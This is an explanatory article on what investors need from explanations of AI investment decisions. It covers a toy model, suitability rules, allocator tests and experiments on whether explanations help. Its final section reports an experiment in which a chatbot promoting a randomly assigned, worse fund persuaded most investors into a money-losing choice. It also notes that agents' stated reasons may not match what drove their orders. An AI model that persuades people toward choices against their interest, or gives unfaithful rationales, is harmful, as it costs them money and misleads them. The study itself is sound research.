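# Explaining AI investment decisions to investors: what they need, and where feature importance, counterfactuals, causal inference and replay succeed or fail

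## What is there to explain when an AI makes an investment decision?

Investment firms, brokers and individual savers use artificial intelligence to forecast returns, pick securities, set the size of each holding and place orders. Most of these systems learn their rules from past data, and the rules are often too complicated for even the people who built the system to read. Explainable AI is the usual name for techniques that try to make such systems understandable. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, points out that the term always raises the question "explainable to whom?" In investing, the audience may be a saver, a portfolio manager deciding whether to act on a recommendation, or an allocator, an institution such as a pension fund that chooses which managers run its money.

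It also matters which step the explanation covers. A share purchase is the last of a chain of steps, and a person who asks why it happened could be asking about any of them.

### From data to an order

*Generative AI for Stock Selection* (Rasekhschaffe, 2026) describes a pipeline that covers the 2,500 largest US companies by market value. It starts from three kinds of daily data: prices and trading volumes, analysts' forecasts of company earnings, and options prices, which reflect how much movement traders expect. Code turns this data into features, which are the inputs to a model. One example is a stock's momentum, or how strongly its price has been rising recently. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, writes the code for many of the features, which human researchers usually do. A second model then uses all of a stock's features to forecast its return. This model consists of many decision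 trees, which are small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

The forecast does not yet settle what to buy. Rasekhschaffe converts each day's forecasts into scores:

score = (the stock's forecast − the average forecast that day) ÷ the standard deviation of that day's forecasts

The procedure limits scores to between -3 and 3, buys the stocks with positive scores and sells short those with negative scores (a short sale profits if the price falls). Each purchase gets a weight equal to its score divided by the sum of all the positive scores. In the main results, orders go through a day later than they ideally could, which is a cautious assumption about how fast a real fund can trade.

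Whether the fund buys a company's stock depends on the day's other forecasts as well as the company's own. Suppose the model forecasts a return of 0.2 percent for a company on a day when the average forecast is 0.1 percent and the standard deviation is 0.05. The score is 2, and the fund takes a large position. If the average were 0.2 percent instead, the same forecast would score zero and the fund would buy nothing. Nothing about the company has changed, so an explanation that lists only the company's own features leaves out part of the reason.

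Errors can also enter before the forecasting model, where a description of that model would not show them. Rasekhschaffe gave the language model incorrect documentation of the data, and the resulting features produced a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability, scaled to a year) of −0.109. With correct documentation, the ratio was 1.27. An analyst could have listed the most influential features in either case.

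The forecasts are also weak, as forecasts of stock returns generally are. The rank correlation between the scores and the returns that followed was between 0.003 and 0.010, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. If a strategy like this makes money, it does so through a very large number of small bets. The forecast for any single stock is barely better than a coin toss, so an explanation of a purchase can be correct even if the purchase loses money.

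Many other forecasting systems predict an excess return, which is an investment's return above a benchmark or a safe rate, and apply a simple rule such as "buy if the forecast exceeds some threshold". The system in *From Prediction to Action* (2026) predicts probabilities for the possible trading actions, and a fixed procedure turns those into entries in a daily report. Some models skip the forecast and map the inputs directly to portfolio weights. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) examines how each feature contributes to the profit a portfolio actually earned. So a claim that momentum "mattered most" is incomplete unless it specifies whether momentum mattered most to the forecast, the weight or the profit.

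Robo-advisers do a different job. The *robo adviser* entry in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's online glossary for investors describes an automated advisory program that usually collects a saver's goals, time horizon, income, other assets and risk tolerance through an online questionnaire, then creates and manages a portfolio to match. Much of what needs explaining is how the answers led to the mix of holdings, which may not involve a forecast for any one company.

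The newest kind is the language-model agent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists "trade execution agents" in its *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026). These agents analyse markets, generate strategies and execute transactions with varying amounts of human oversight. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the broker was making agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models available to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers type instructions in plain English, from a simple order for $200 of Ford stock to an open-ended strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. They can limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to seek approval before each transaction. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical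 version.

An agent of this kind has no fixed list of features and no formula to inspect. It may consult several sources and work through many steps before it decides on an order. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the regulator's 2026 oversight report, warns that such multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. An agent can write out its reasons when a customer asks, but those reasons may not describe what produced the order.

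### A small example model

Real systems are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. The following model is invented. Nobody estimated it from data and nobody should trade on it. It has two features:

- R is an earnings-revision score, which measures how far analysts have recently raised or lowered their forecasts of a company's profits.
- M is the stock's price momentum.

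Both are standardised, so 0 is the average across all stocks and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model forecasts next month's excess return, in percent, as

f = R + R×M

and it buys the stock if f is at least 1.5. The stock in question has R = 1 and M = 1. The forecast is therefore 1 + 1×1 = 2 percent, and the model buys.

The forecast includes the product R×M so that momentum affects it only by strengthening or weakening the effect of revisions. If R is 0, the forecast is 0 whatever the momentum. Large machine-learned models contain many such interactions, which are a good part of why they are hard to explain.

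### What "why did it buy?" can mean

One thing to explain is what the model computed. In the example, the complete explanation is that R and M were both 1, so f was 2, which is above 1.5. How closely an explanation matches the model's computation is called its faithfulness. "It bought because the company's new product is selling well" would be unfaithful even if the product were selling well, because the model has no input about products. "It bought because analysts raised their forecasts" is better but still misleading, because with the same revisions and average momentum, the model would have forecast only 1 percent and not bought.

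Explaining one decision is different from describing a model. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever et al., 2023) uses the common terms "local" for the reasons behind a particular outcome and "global" for the model's overall reasoning. The two can differ greatly. One extra unit of momentum adds a percentage point to the forecast for the stock with R = 1, but subtracts a point for a stock with R = −1. Because R averages zero across all stocks, the average effect of extra momentum is also zero. An investor who saw only that average would conclude that momentum hardly matters to the model, even though it decided this purchase.

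A formula this short is its own explanation, and CFA Institute calls models of that type interpretable from the outset. For more complex models, such as neural networks or Rasekhschaffe's trees, people rely on after-the-fact methods. The best known are feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to one prediction. Writers in this area use terms inconsistently. Yeo and colleagues use "interpretability" for how and why a model works and "explainability" for the ability to put its results in human terms, while other writers nearly reverse the two definitions.

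Someone considering buying the stock may instead want to know why companies with rising forecasts and rising prices would go on to outperform others, which the formula doesn't explain. *Momentum Strategies* (Chan, Jegadeesh and Lakonishok, 1995) offers one possible answer. It found that past returns and past earnings surprises each predicted large later drifts in returns, even after controlling for the other, and that analysts were also slow to adjust their forecasts to past news. The paper interprets this as the market responding only gradually to new information, so a buyer who acts on the news early profits from the rest of the adjustment. This is a reason to be interested in features like R and M, but it doesn't support this particular formula, because the paper found that past returns had predictive power of their own and the example model gives momentum none.

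Why the trade works affects when it would stop working. Economists usually attribute the extra return either to risk, meaning investors are paid for holding stocks that do badly in bad times, or to mispricing, meaning other investors are making a mistake. Mispricing can disappear once enough traders exploit it, while payment for risk should last longer but bring occasional heavy losses.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) seriously challenges the idea that knowing the reason helps. It compares about 200 published return predictors with predictors found by a brute-force search of 29,000 accounting ratios for any that passed a common test of statistical significance. After the original sample periods ended, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their earlier returns and the brute-force ones kept 51 percent. The original papers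 attributed 18 percent of the published predictors to risk and 59 percent to mispricing, and left the rest uncertain. The predictors attributed to risk did, if anything, worse than their brute-force counterparts, although they should have been the most durable.

I don't think this shows that the market-level question is pointless. Chen and colleagues tested the explanations that finance journals published between 1973 and 2016, many of which may simply have been wrong. They also measured average persistence, which is weak evidence of whether a correct explanation would help an investor foresee a particular failure. But the result does mean that a plausible economic story attached to a trade, even a peer-reviewed one, deserves less weight than most people would give it.

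The question can also be whether the purchase suits the person whose money it is. US brokerage rules have long treated this as separate from the merits of the security. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-31* distinguishes two kinds of suitability. Reasonable-basis suitability requires a firm to understand a recommendation's risks and rewards and conclude that it suits at least some investors. Customer-specific suitability requires grounds for believing that it suits the particular customer. Regulation Best Interest, the federal standard that has governed brokers' recommendations to retail customers since 2020, keeps this division. FINRA's customer profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance.

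The example model contains none of that. It gives the same f = 2 to a thirty-year-old with a steady salary and to a retiree who needs the cash in six weeks, and no analysis of R and M, however faithful, could show that the purchase was wrong for the retiree. A robo-adviser at least has the relevant inputs. With trading agents, it is unclear whether anyone besides the customer has to check that an investment suits the customer. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. FINRA's suitability rule applies only to recommendations, so if Robinhood is right, the customer has to judge whether the investment fits. Roberts adds that the law is unsettled.

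### Where the call for causal inference and replay comes from

The proposal to explain investment decisions through causal inference and replay comes from computer systems research. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) listed "explainable decisions" as one of nine research directions. It called for systems that record the computations behind a decision and can faithfully replay them, first on the original input and then on altered versions, to find which features of the input caused the result. In one of its examples, a security camera raises a false alarm, and the system is rerun with different regions of the picture masked to see when the alarm signal weakens.

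Stoica and colleagues also wanted to know what other mechanisms could have led to the same outcome, and how plausible each was. Rerunning the model is often not enough to answer this, and other data may be needed. The question belongs to causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone changed one thing and let the consequences follow. In the example, setting M to zero in a file and rerunning the formula shows what the model does with momentum, but it doesn't change the company's share price or affect anyone trading the shares.

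*FinBrain* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, August 2018) brought the idea into finance. The paper surveys AI in wealth management, credit, fraud detection and other areas, and ends with four open issues, the first being "explainable financial agents and causality". The wording of that issue closely follows the Berkeley paper, which the survey cites elsewhere. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues wrote that an explainable agent should identify the input properties responsible for a decision and capture causal relations well enough to answer counterfactual questions. Replay with altered past inputs would measure feature importance, and causal inference would improve understanding of the real-world environment. In effect, they were asking for an explanation of both the computation and the market. That part of their argument does not address whether a decision suits the individual investor.

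Both papers set an agenda, but neither reports an experiment on it. Zheng and colleagues give the subject one paragraph, in which they suggest a type of modular neural network that might be suitable but do not build one. They justify the effort largely by stating that investors require understanding before they commit to risky decisions, and they cite no study to support this. The claim that investors insist on understanding before they hand over money needs evidence, though it is easy to accept that they ought to have it.

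## What do investors need to know before they commit money?

There is less evidence that investors insist on explanations than industry publications suggest. CFA Institute's 2025 report on explainable AI describes opacity as the "second-biggest impediment" to wider use of AI, in the view of investment professionals. InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* (2025), an opinion article by the report's author, repeats the claim. Both refer to a survey that CFA Institute ran in early 2024, but the full results, in *Creating Value from Big Data in the Investment Management Process* (Wilson, 2025), don't fully support it. On a question about risks and governance, 46 percent of respondents picked models that nobody can explain, second to data privacy at 50 percent. On a separate question about obstacles to adoption, the top answers were a shortage of trained staff and poor data (41 percent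 each), then law and regulation (32 percent), and explainability isn't in the published list of answers.

Many professionals worry about opaque models, but the survey doesn't show that opacity stops their firms from using them. CFA Institute invited 59,314 members and received only 104 to 569 valid answers, depending on the question. All respondents were members, so the survey doesn't show what ordinary savers want.

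For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees generally said a system had to be accurate and compliant before anyone would consider it. Ease of understanding mattered next, when colleagues decided whether to use the system. Most of the examples come from banking, and European firms are over-represented, so this is only indirect evidence about investing.

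What people need differs from what they insist on, and it depends on the decision they face. CFA Institute's report sorts needs by role. For instance, data scientists want to find faults in the model, while internal auditors want to compare it with human judgment. According to the report, investors want to know why a system recommends certain stocks or funds and how market shifts would affect their portfolio, in terms a non-expert can follow. This is sensible, but the report has no separate entry for allocators, and its entry for investors leaves out who profits from the recommendation.

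### A saver

A saver who receives a recommendation needs to know whether it suits them, what they could lose and who gains if they accept. The explanation should mostly describe the saver and the product, with amounts in money. The retiree from the previous section could be told, "This puts $20,000 into one company. A bad month could cost you $5,000, and you told us you need the money in six weeks." The retiree can then decline, invest less, or correct a mistake in the questionnaire.

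In the European Union, firms are responsible for judging whether an investment is suitable for a client. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains this duty in *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). MiFID II is the main EU law on investment services. Firms should not suggest that the client decides what is suitable, or ask the client to confirm that an investment is suitable, and a disclaimer does not reduce the firm's responsibility. Robinhood's position on trading agents, by contrast, leaves responsibility with the customer.

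The guidelines also list what a robo-adviser should tell its clients:

- how far humans are involved, and whether and how a client can reach one
- that the client's answers directly affect what the system recommends or does
- what information the system uses, such as whether the questionnaire is the only source
- how and when the firm will update that information

ESMA also suggests that firms show clients understandable examples of the gains and losses that come with different levels of risk, and assess the clients' responses. A firm that advises a retail client must provide a suitability report, which explains how the advice fits the client's objectives and circumstances. This requirement is the closest EU investment law comes to a personal right to an explanation. But it concerns whether the product suits the client, so a firm could comply without describing how its model forecasts returns.

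Investors can easily overlook who gains from a recommendation, because the answer may lie outside the model. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.2 percent a year and the other 1 percent. On $50,000, the difference is $400 a year. If a robo-adviser picks the expensive fund because its parent company runs it, an accurate account of how the saver's answers led to "60 percent in shares" would leave out the most important fact, which is that the parent company gains from the choice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has raised concerns about conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive analytics with retail investors, as InvestmentNews notes, but it withdrew its proposed rules in June 2025. Brokers' general duties on conflicts still apply.

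### An allocator, and the test of a single trade

An allocator decides whether to hire a manager, how much money to invest and when to withdraw it. It can't check every trade, but it can find out whether the manager can explain one. CFA Institute's August blog post *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain* (2026) tests this by asking managers to walk through a specific trade from the previous quarter: which signals fired, what factors were present, and why the model made that decision. The allocator should choose the trade if possible, because a manager can prepare a general description of the model in advance.

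The post is one person's opinion, based on an unstated number of meetings, and CFA Institute does not necessarily share it. It contains no data on whether managers who pass the test earn better returns. Its distinctions are still useful, and the example model illustrates them. Suppose the allocator asks about the purchase with R = 1 and M = 1.

Many managers would begin by describing how the firm screens the market, scores each stock and sends the scores to a program that builds the portfolio. That description may be accurate, but it applies equally to every other trade the firm has made. The post calls an answer "concerning" if the manager cannot reconstruct the decision and falls back on the fund's overall returns, or admits that the team trusts the model's output without understanding it.

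In a "standard" answer, the manager can identify the signals but struggles to give an economic reason for their effect. The manager reports that revisions and momentum were both one standard deviation above average and that both contributed to the forecast, perhaps with a chart of SHAP values. The author doesn't consider this disqualifying, particularly for complex models, but would ask whether anyone else on the team could give the reason.

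In a "strong" answer, the manager gives the inputs, the 2 percent forecast and the 1.5 percent threshold, and says that with average momentum the forecast would have been 1 percent and the fund would not have bought. The manager then explains that the formula should work because investors are slow to absorb analysts' revisions, and a rising price suggests that the adjustment has started but not finished. An especially good manager would also volunteer the formula's weakness, that it gives momentum no effect of its own.

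A manager could do well on the last part just by being fluent. The story about slow investors fits almost any stock whose price has been rising, including one the model bought for some other reason. Allocators can make bluffing harder by asking about a trade that lost money, or why the fund bought only one of two similar stocks. They can also ask to see the inputs the firm stored on the day of the trade.

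A single trade is also a poor test of the strategy. In a fund like the one Rasekhschaffe describes, where each forecast is barely better than chance, an investor can learn almost nothing from the reasons for one purchase about whether the whole portfolio will make money. Asking about a trade is mainly a way to check whether the manager keeps proper records and understands the system, which an allocator has good reason to do before investing.

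The post links the test to CFA Institute's *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis* (2024), part of the professional code that binds the institute's members. The standard requires a "reasonable and adequate basis" for any investment recommendation or action. People who use a model must understand its assumptions, its limitations and how its results enter the decision, but they don't need to master every technical detail. People who build models must also understand the technical side. The test goes further than the standard, which doesn't require managers to reconstruct individual trades.

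In one of the standard's invented cases, Reichardt runs a bond fund using a colleague's credit model, which he knows only superficially. The colleague neglects the model and patches it badly. By the time the colleague discovers that it has been producing nonsense, Reichardt has traded on it. Both men violate the standard, the colleague because of the model's quality and Reichardt because he relied on something he did not understand.

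### A portfolio manager or risk officer

Once the money is invested, people inside the firm can shrink a position, hedge it, overrule the model or switch it off. To do any of this sensibly, they need to know when the model is likely to stop working and whether its holdings amount to one bet or several.

An explanation of each trade can completely miss the second point. Imagine that the example model buys 100 different stocks, all with high revisions and high momentum. Each purchase has a correct explanation, and the portfolio looks diversified. But every position depends on investors continuing to react slowly to analysts' revisions. If N holdings have equal size and volatility, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then the portfolio is as risky as one made up of this many unrelated holdings:

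N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

A portfolio of 100 stocks is equivalent to about 5 independent bets if the correlation between the stocks is 0.2, and about 34 if it is 0.02. A risk officer would therefore learn more from one sentence about what the holdings have in common than from 100 separate accounts of why the model bought them.

CFA Institute's standard includes a case with a similar failure. Liakos sells a client a derivatives strategy designed to profit if commodity prices become more volatile. Several teams build the parts, and each part passes its own checks, but nobody tests the whole strategy. Volatility rises as the client predicted, yet the strategy loses heavily because some parts work against others in extreme conditions. The standard finds Liakos at fault and requires members to be able to explain the statistical significance of a model's results to clients.

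A fund can best explain when a model will stop working by naming something to watch and how to respond. For the example model, a risk officer might track how stocks across the whole market perform in the month after analysts raise their forecasts. If the usual gain disappears for a year, the model's premise probably no longer holds, and the fund should cut its positions even if it has not lost money yet. Firms often monitor the model's errors instead. One professional interviewed by Evite and colleagues described quarterly checks of a model's fit and errors, which can reveal problems such as a drop in the input data. These checks are useful, but they detect a failure only after it has begun to affect the forecasts.

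The database may also contain no example of the conditions that would break the model. In another of the standard's cases, an analyst, Thompson, tests securities built from subprime mortgages. He insists on a scenario in which house prices fall by 10 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the second, then stay flat for three years. His manager objects that the firm's data contains no such fall. Thompson runs the scenario anyway and decides against the investment. A feature-importance chart drawn from the same data could not have shown him the risk, because house prices in that data had only risen. He needed to know that the securities paid out because homeowners kept repaying or refinancing while prices rose.

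### A supervisor, and what the rules require

A supervisor usually gets involved later, perhaps after a complaint, and has to judge whether the firm can justify a decision and reconstruct how it was made. The supervisor may close the case, order the firm to change its controls or impose a penalty. The firm needs to support its explanation with a record of the inputs, the model version, the output and any human approval. If the example fund raised its threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 the following week and kept only the new version, a rerun would wrongly suggest that the model never bought the stock.

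ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) applies MiFID II to firms that use AI in services for retail investors. It calls for records of how a firm uses AI, covering the decision-making process, data sources, algorithms and changes over time. Management remains responsible for decisions whether people or machines make them, and should have an appropriate understanding of how the firm uses AI. ESMA also notes that opacity can make an underperforming strategy harder to fix. The guidance also covers staff use of outside tools such as ChatGPT, even without senior management's knowledge.

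Clients are entitled to less information than supervisors. Under the same statement, firms should be open about the role of AI in their investment decisions and disclose when a client is dealing with a chatbot. They don't have to tell the client why the system made a particular trade. ESMA (2024) announced the statement as initial guidance and left open whether further action would follow.

The EU's separate AI Act currently changes little for investors. In *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, Clancy (2026) reported in June that the EU had delayed the law's duties for high-risk systems, but that the duty to disclose chatbots would still apply from August. High-risk systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness but not those that pick securities, so the delay matters more to borrowers than to investors.

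Other countries mostly apply older, general duties to AI. In the United States, these include Regulation Best Interest for brokers and long-standing principles for managing model risk for banks. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to communicate in ways retail customers can understand and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Canada's securities regulators confirmed in a 2024 notice that existing securities law covers AI systems as it does other technology. None of these gives a fund's investors a general right to know the reasons for individual trades.

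Refused borrowers do have such a right under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give "specific and accurate reasons" when they turn someone down. Borrowers and investors are in different positions, although CFA Institute's online summary of its report puts "retail consumers and investors" in one group that needs simple justifications. A refused borrower wants to know what caused a decision the lender has already made, in order to correct an error, challenge discrimination or apply again. "With $5,000 more income, you would have qualified" gives the borrower something to aim for. A saver can't raise a company's momentum, and is mainly uncertain about what the market will do next. Much of the work on explainable AI in finance concerns lending, and its lessons may not apply to investing.

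### The case for a model nobody can explain

One can reasonably argue that allocators shouldn't demand economic explanations at all. If a fund has a long record with real money, strict limits on losses and position sizes, and thousands of small, largely unrelated holdings, that is solid evidence, and an explanation adds little to it. Demanding one could even do harm by steering money towards managers who are good at telling stories and away from patterns that are profitable partly because nobody has found a neat explanation for them.

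Chen and colleagues found that published and brute-force predictors performed about equally, which supports this. Even the CFA Institute blog post accepts that a manager who can't explain a trade may have a good model. In lending, one person Evite and colleagues interviewed described black-box credit models, built on unconventional data, that helped a bank expand its credit card base by 40 percent while staying within its risk appetite.

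The strength of this argument depends on how good the track record is. A rough test is to multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years; if the result is 2 or more, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches 2 in four years, but one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen, and few models stay the same for that long. If the firm recently rebuilt its model, most of the record belongs to a different model. Selection weakens the evidence further, because among 200 managers with no skill, about five would pass the test by luck, and those five are the most likely to pitch to allocators.

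Some strategies also produce misleading track records. Suppose a fund gains 1 percent in a normal month but has a 1-in-40 chance each month of losing half its value. On average, it loses almost 0.3 percent a month. Yet it has a 40 percent chance of going three years without a loss, and it would then show a return of nearly 13 percent a year with no variation. No statistical test of those returns would reveal the danger, but a plain description of what the fund does, such as "we sell insurance against market crashes", would.

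CFA Institute's standard includes a case much like this. A hedge fund reports returns of 20 percent over its first three years, then loses 60 percent of its value six months after an adviser named Newbury puts a client into it. According to the standard, Newbury did nothing wrong, because he had examined the managers, fees and risks as well as the record, and the client wanted aggressive investments. The prospectus had disclosed that the fund borrowed heavily to bet on one sector. But an analyst who picks whichever fund on a list has the highest recent returns violates the standard.

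The argument from diversification also relies on a kind of explanation, because calling thousands of holdings largely unrelated is a claim about what drives them. Past correlations are only partial evidence for that claim, since holdings that usually move separately can fall together in a crisis. Limits on each position don't help much if all the positions fail for the same reason.

An allocator can therefore reasonably invest in a model whose individual signals nobody can explain, if the track record is long enough given its Sharpe ratio and the manager can describe the portfolio's overall exposures. The allocator should demand more explanation when the record reveals less about rare losses. Even from the best record, a saver can't tell whether a fund suits them, and a supervisor can't tell what happened on a given day.

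### What makes an explanation useful

Five criteria follow from these needs. Few explanations will do well on all of them, and different readers should weigh them differently.

1. It is faithful. The explanation matches what the model computed, and someone other than the manager can check this against stored inputs and the version of the model in use at the time.
2. It is specific to the decision. If the same account would fit a stock that the fund sold, it doesn't explain why the fund bought this one.
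3. It is economically grounded. It gives a reason why the trade should pay, preferably one with other consequences that data could contradict.
4. It is informative about failure. It names conditions under which the reader should expect to lose money, how much they could lose, and which other holdings would suffer at the same time.
5. It is usable by its reader. One data scientist told Evite and colleagues about showing SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients and could not follow them. The data scientist ended up sorting the effects by hand into linear, inverse and complex. That made the results understandable at some cost in detail, so a firm that simplifies in this way should keep the full version for anyone who needs to check it.

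## Do explanations improve investors' decisions?

An explanation could meet all five of these criteria and still leave its reader's decisions no better. Several recent experiments bear on whether explanations help, but they measure four different outcomes, which people often lump together:

- trust, or what people report thinking of the adviser, usually in a questionnaire
- uptake, or how far they move towards the advice
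- discrimination, or how much more often they follow good advice than bad
- results, or how much money they end up with, given the risk they took

Higher uptake can improve results without any improvement in discrimination. Suppose a share a of an adviser's buy-or-don't-buy recommendations is right. An investor follows a share g of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones, and otherwise does the opposite. The investor's share of correct decisions is then

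a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose the example model makes 100 recommendations and 60 are right. An investor who follows half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones makes 50 correct decisions, by following 30 right recommendations and rejecting 20 wrong ones. If an explanation makes every recommendation more convincing, so that the investor follows 70 percent of both kinds, the total rises to 42 + 12 = 54, although the investor is no better at spotting mistakes. If only 40 of the 100 were right, the same explanation would cut the total from 50 to 46. An explanation that led the investor to follow 70 percent of the right recommendations and 30 percent of the wrong ones would produce 70 correct decisions whether 60 or 40 of the recommendations were right.

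Investors' ability to tell good advice from bad is hard to measure, because a recommendation's return often reflects luck rather than its quality. An experiment needs a standard for good advice that doesn't depend on luck, and few experiments have one.

### Trust and the feeling of understanding

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether savers would care about a mathematical proof that a robo-adviser respects its client's wishes. Formal verification uses automated proof techniques to check that a property holds for every possible input, for instance that the system never recommends a risky portfolio to someone who has asked for a safe one. Such a proof is about the strongest assurance a firm could offer, and it covers something close to what a saver most needs to know.

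The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. Three groups had a robo-adviser. One read nothing about quality checks on it, another read that an outside agency had certified it, and the third read that it had been "mathematically verified". A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

Trust in the three robo-advisers did not really differ, averaging 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04, in that order, on a five-point scale. The average amounts invested were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and those differences could also be due to chance. The median was higher for the verified adviser (€65,000, against €50,000 for the other two), but that difference wasn't reliable either in a test suited to such uneven data. The only clear effect was on people's sense of knowing how the adviser worked, which rose from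 2.95 without any assurance to 3.30 with the proof.

So the participants felt better informed, but they didn't trust the adviser more or give it detectably more money. Their trust did change when they learned how the investment had turned out after five imaginary years, with either a gain of 10 percent a year or a loss of 3 percent. That reaction is understandable, but the results were a poor guide to whether the adviser deserved trust, because the researchers had assigned the gains and losses at random.

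Participants invested imaginary money and read only a short description of the proof, with a caveat that it did not ensure proper working standards. A proof that a trusted adviser explained in person might have more effect. Participants who reported more trust did invest more (the correlation was 0.46). But an assurance can make people feel they understand more without changing their trust or behaviour, so a survey in which customers say an explanation helped them understand is weak evidence of any other effect.

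### Whether a rationale changes what savers do

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary saver's decision. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions require them to choose their own investments. Each employee divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI system's recommended portfolio, and could then revise their first choice. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

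The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommended portfolios. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 30 percent of the money into a single very-high-risk product. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, spread the money over ten products and put 40 percent into the two safest. Half the participants also saw a short paragraph about how the portfolio balanced stability against return and why it put little or no money into some products.

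To measure how closely people followed the advice, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. People who received the aggressive recommendation chose portfolios that averaged 0.37 higher than those of people who received the conservative one, so their choices reflected about 37 percent of the difference in advice. This difference was 0.32 among people who weren't given the rationale and 0.41 among those who were, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

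Rationales may still have an effect. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range for the gap of about −0.04 to 0.22, and at the top of that range, the rationale would have increased uptake by two-thirds. The experiment was large enough to show that people respond to AI advice, but not to determine how much a few sentences of reasoning add.

The study also couldn't show whether anyone made better decisions. A lottery picked each saver's recommendation without regard to their circumstances, so there was no right response to it. Being assigned the aggressive portfolio raised the volatility of people's final choices by about 2 percentage points and their expected return by about 1.2, so the choice of language model in effect determined how much risk some people took with their pensions. Return per unit of risk showed no detectable change.

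After making their decisions, 27 percent of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 percent had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. Some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Still, the rationale was purely qualitative, and stating the expected return and volatility of both portfolios could have corrected the mistake.

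An older experiment did find that explanations affect uptake, at least at certain moments. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), 449 people in the United States ran a virtual lemonade stand for two weeks of game time, with coins worth two cents each. Players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, decided how many cups to make, and then saw an adviser's number, which they could accept or ignore. The advice followed the same pattern for everyone, and only the sentence around it changed. Some players saw just the number. Others read that an algorithm had based it on years of data from lemonade stands. Two further versions added to this explanation, one with the player's previous sales and market demand and the other with the words "with 90 percent certainty". Another group believed the advice came from a human expert.

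When the advice first appeared, 73 percent of players who saw the statement of certainty accepted it, compared with an average of 57 percent for the other explanations. That difference disappeared after several days of perfect advice. The researchers then had the adviser recommend ten cups on a day when nobody bought any. The next day, acceptance fell by 41 percent among players who saw only the number, 21 percent among those who saw the statement of certainty and 16 percent among those who saw the list of features.

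Ben David and colleagues treat the smaller drops as a benefit, and in this game they were, because the advice became accurate again. But players couldn't have known that from the labels, which would presumably have reassured them just as much if the adviser had stayed inaccurate. The explanation made the drops smaller even though it was unfaithful. The researchers had set the good recommendations to match the demand they were about to reveal, so the listed features hadn't produced them.

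Some of the evidence is weak, because both comparisons only just reached statistical significance in a study that made many comparisons. Players were also willing to pay more for AI advice that came with an explanation, 1.8 coins against 1.0, or about a cent and a half more. The stakes were tiny, but this suggests that firms selling advice have a commercial reason to add reassuring explanations.

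### A good argument for the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found a way to remove luck from the measurement. In an online experiment in April and May 2026, investors chose how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3 percent. For an investor who puts in x each period, the final value is proportional to

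(x − 2) × 0.91 with provider A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B

The index multiplies both amounts equally, so its performance can't change which is larger. At x = 45, A gives 39.1 and B gives 37.8. At x = 100, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2. B is better when x is at least 67 and A is better below that, so one of the two choices is always a mistake. Investors who made it lost a small amount of real money.

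Some investors chose alone, while others first exchanged messages with an adviser, either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or a person whose bonus depended on the investor's choice. A random draw decided which provider the adviser would promote. The final sample of 3,700 participants included people who played the adviser or the bank. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund. Its last column averages the previous two, which gives roughly the percentage to expect if the adviser were equally likely to promote either fund.

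| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63.7 |
| Chatbot, neutral label | 87.2 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1 | 48.8 | 64.5 |
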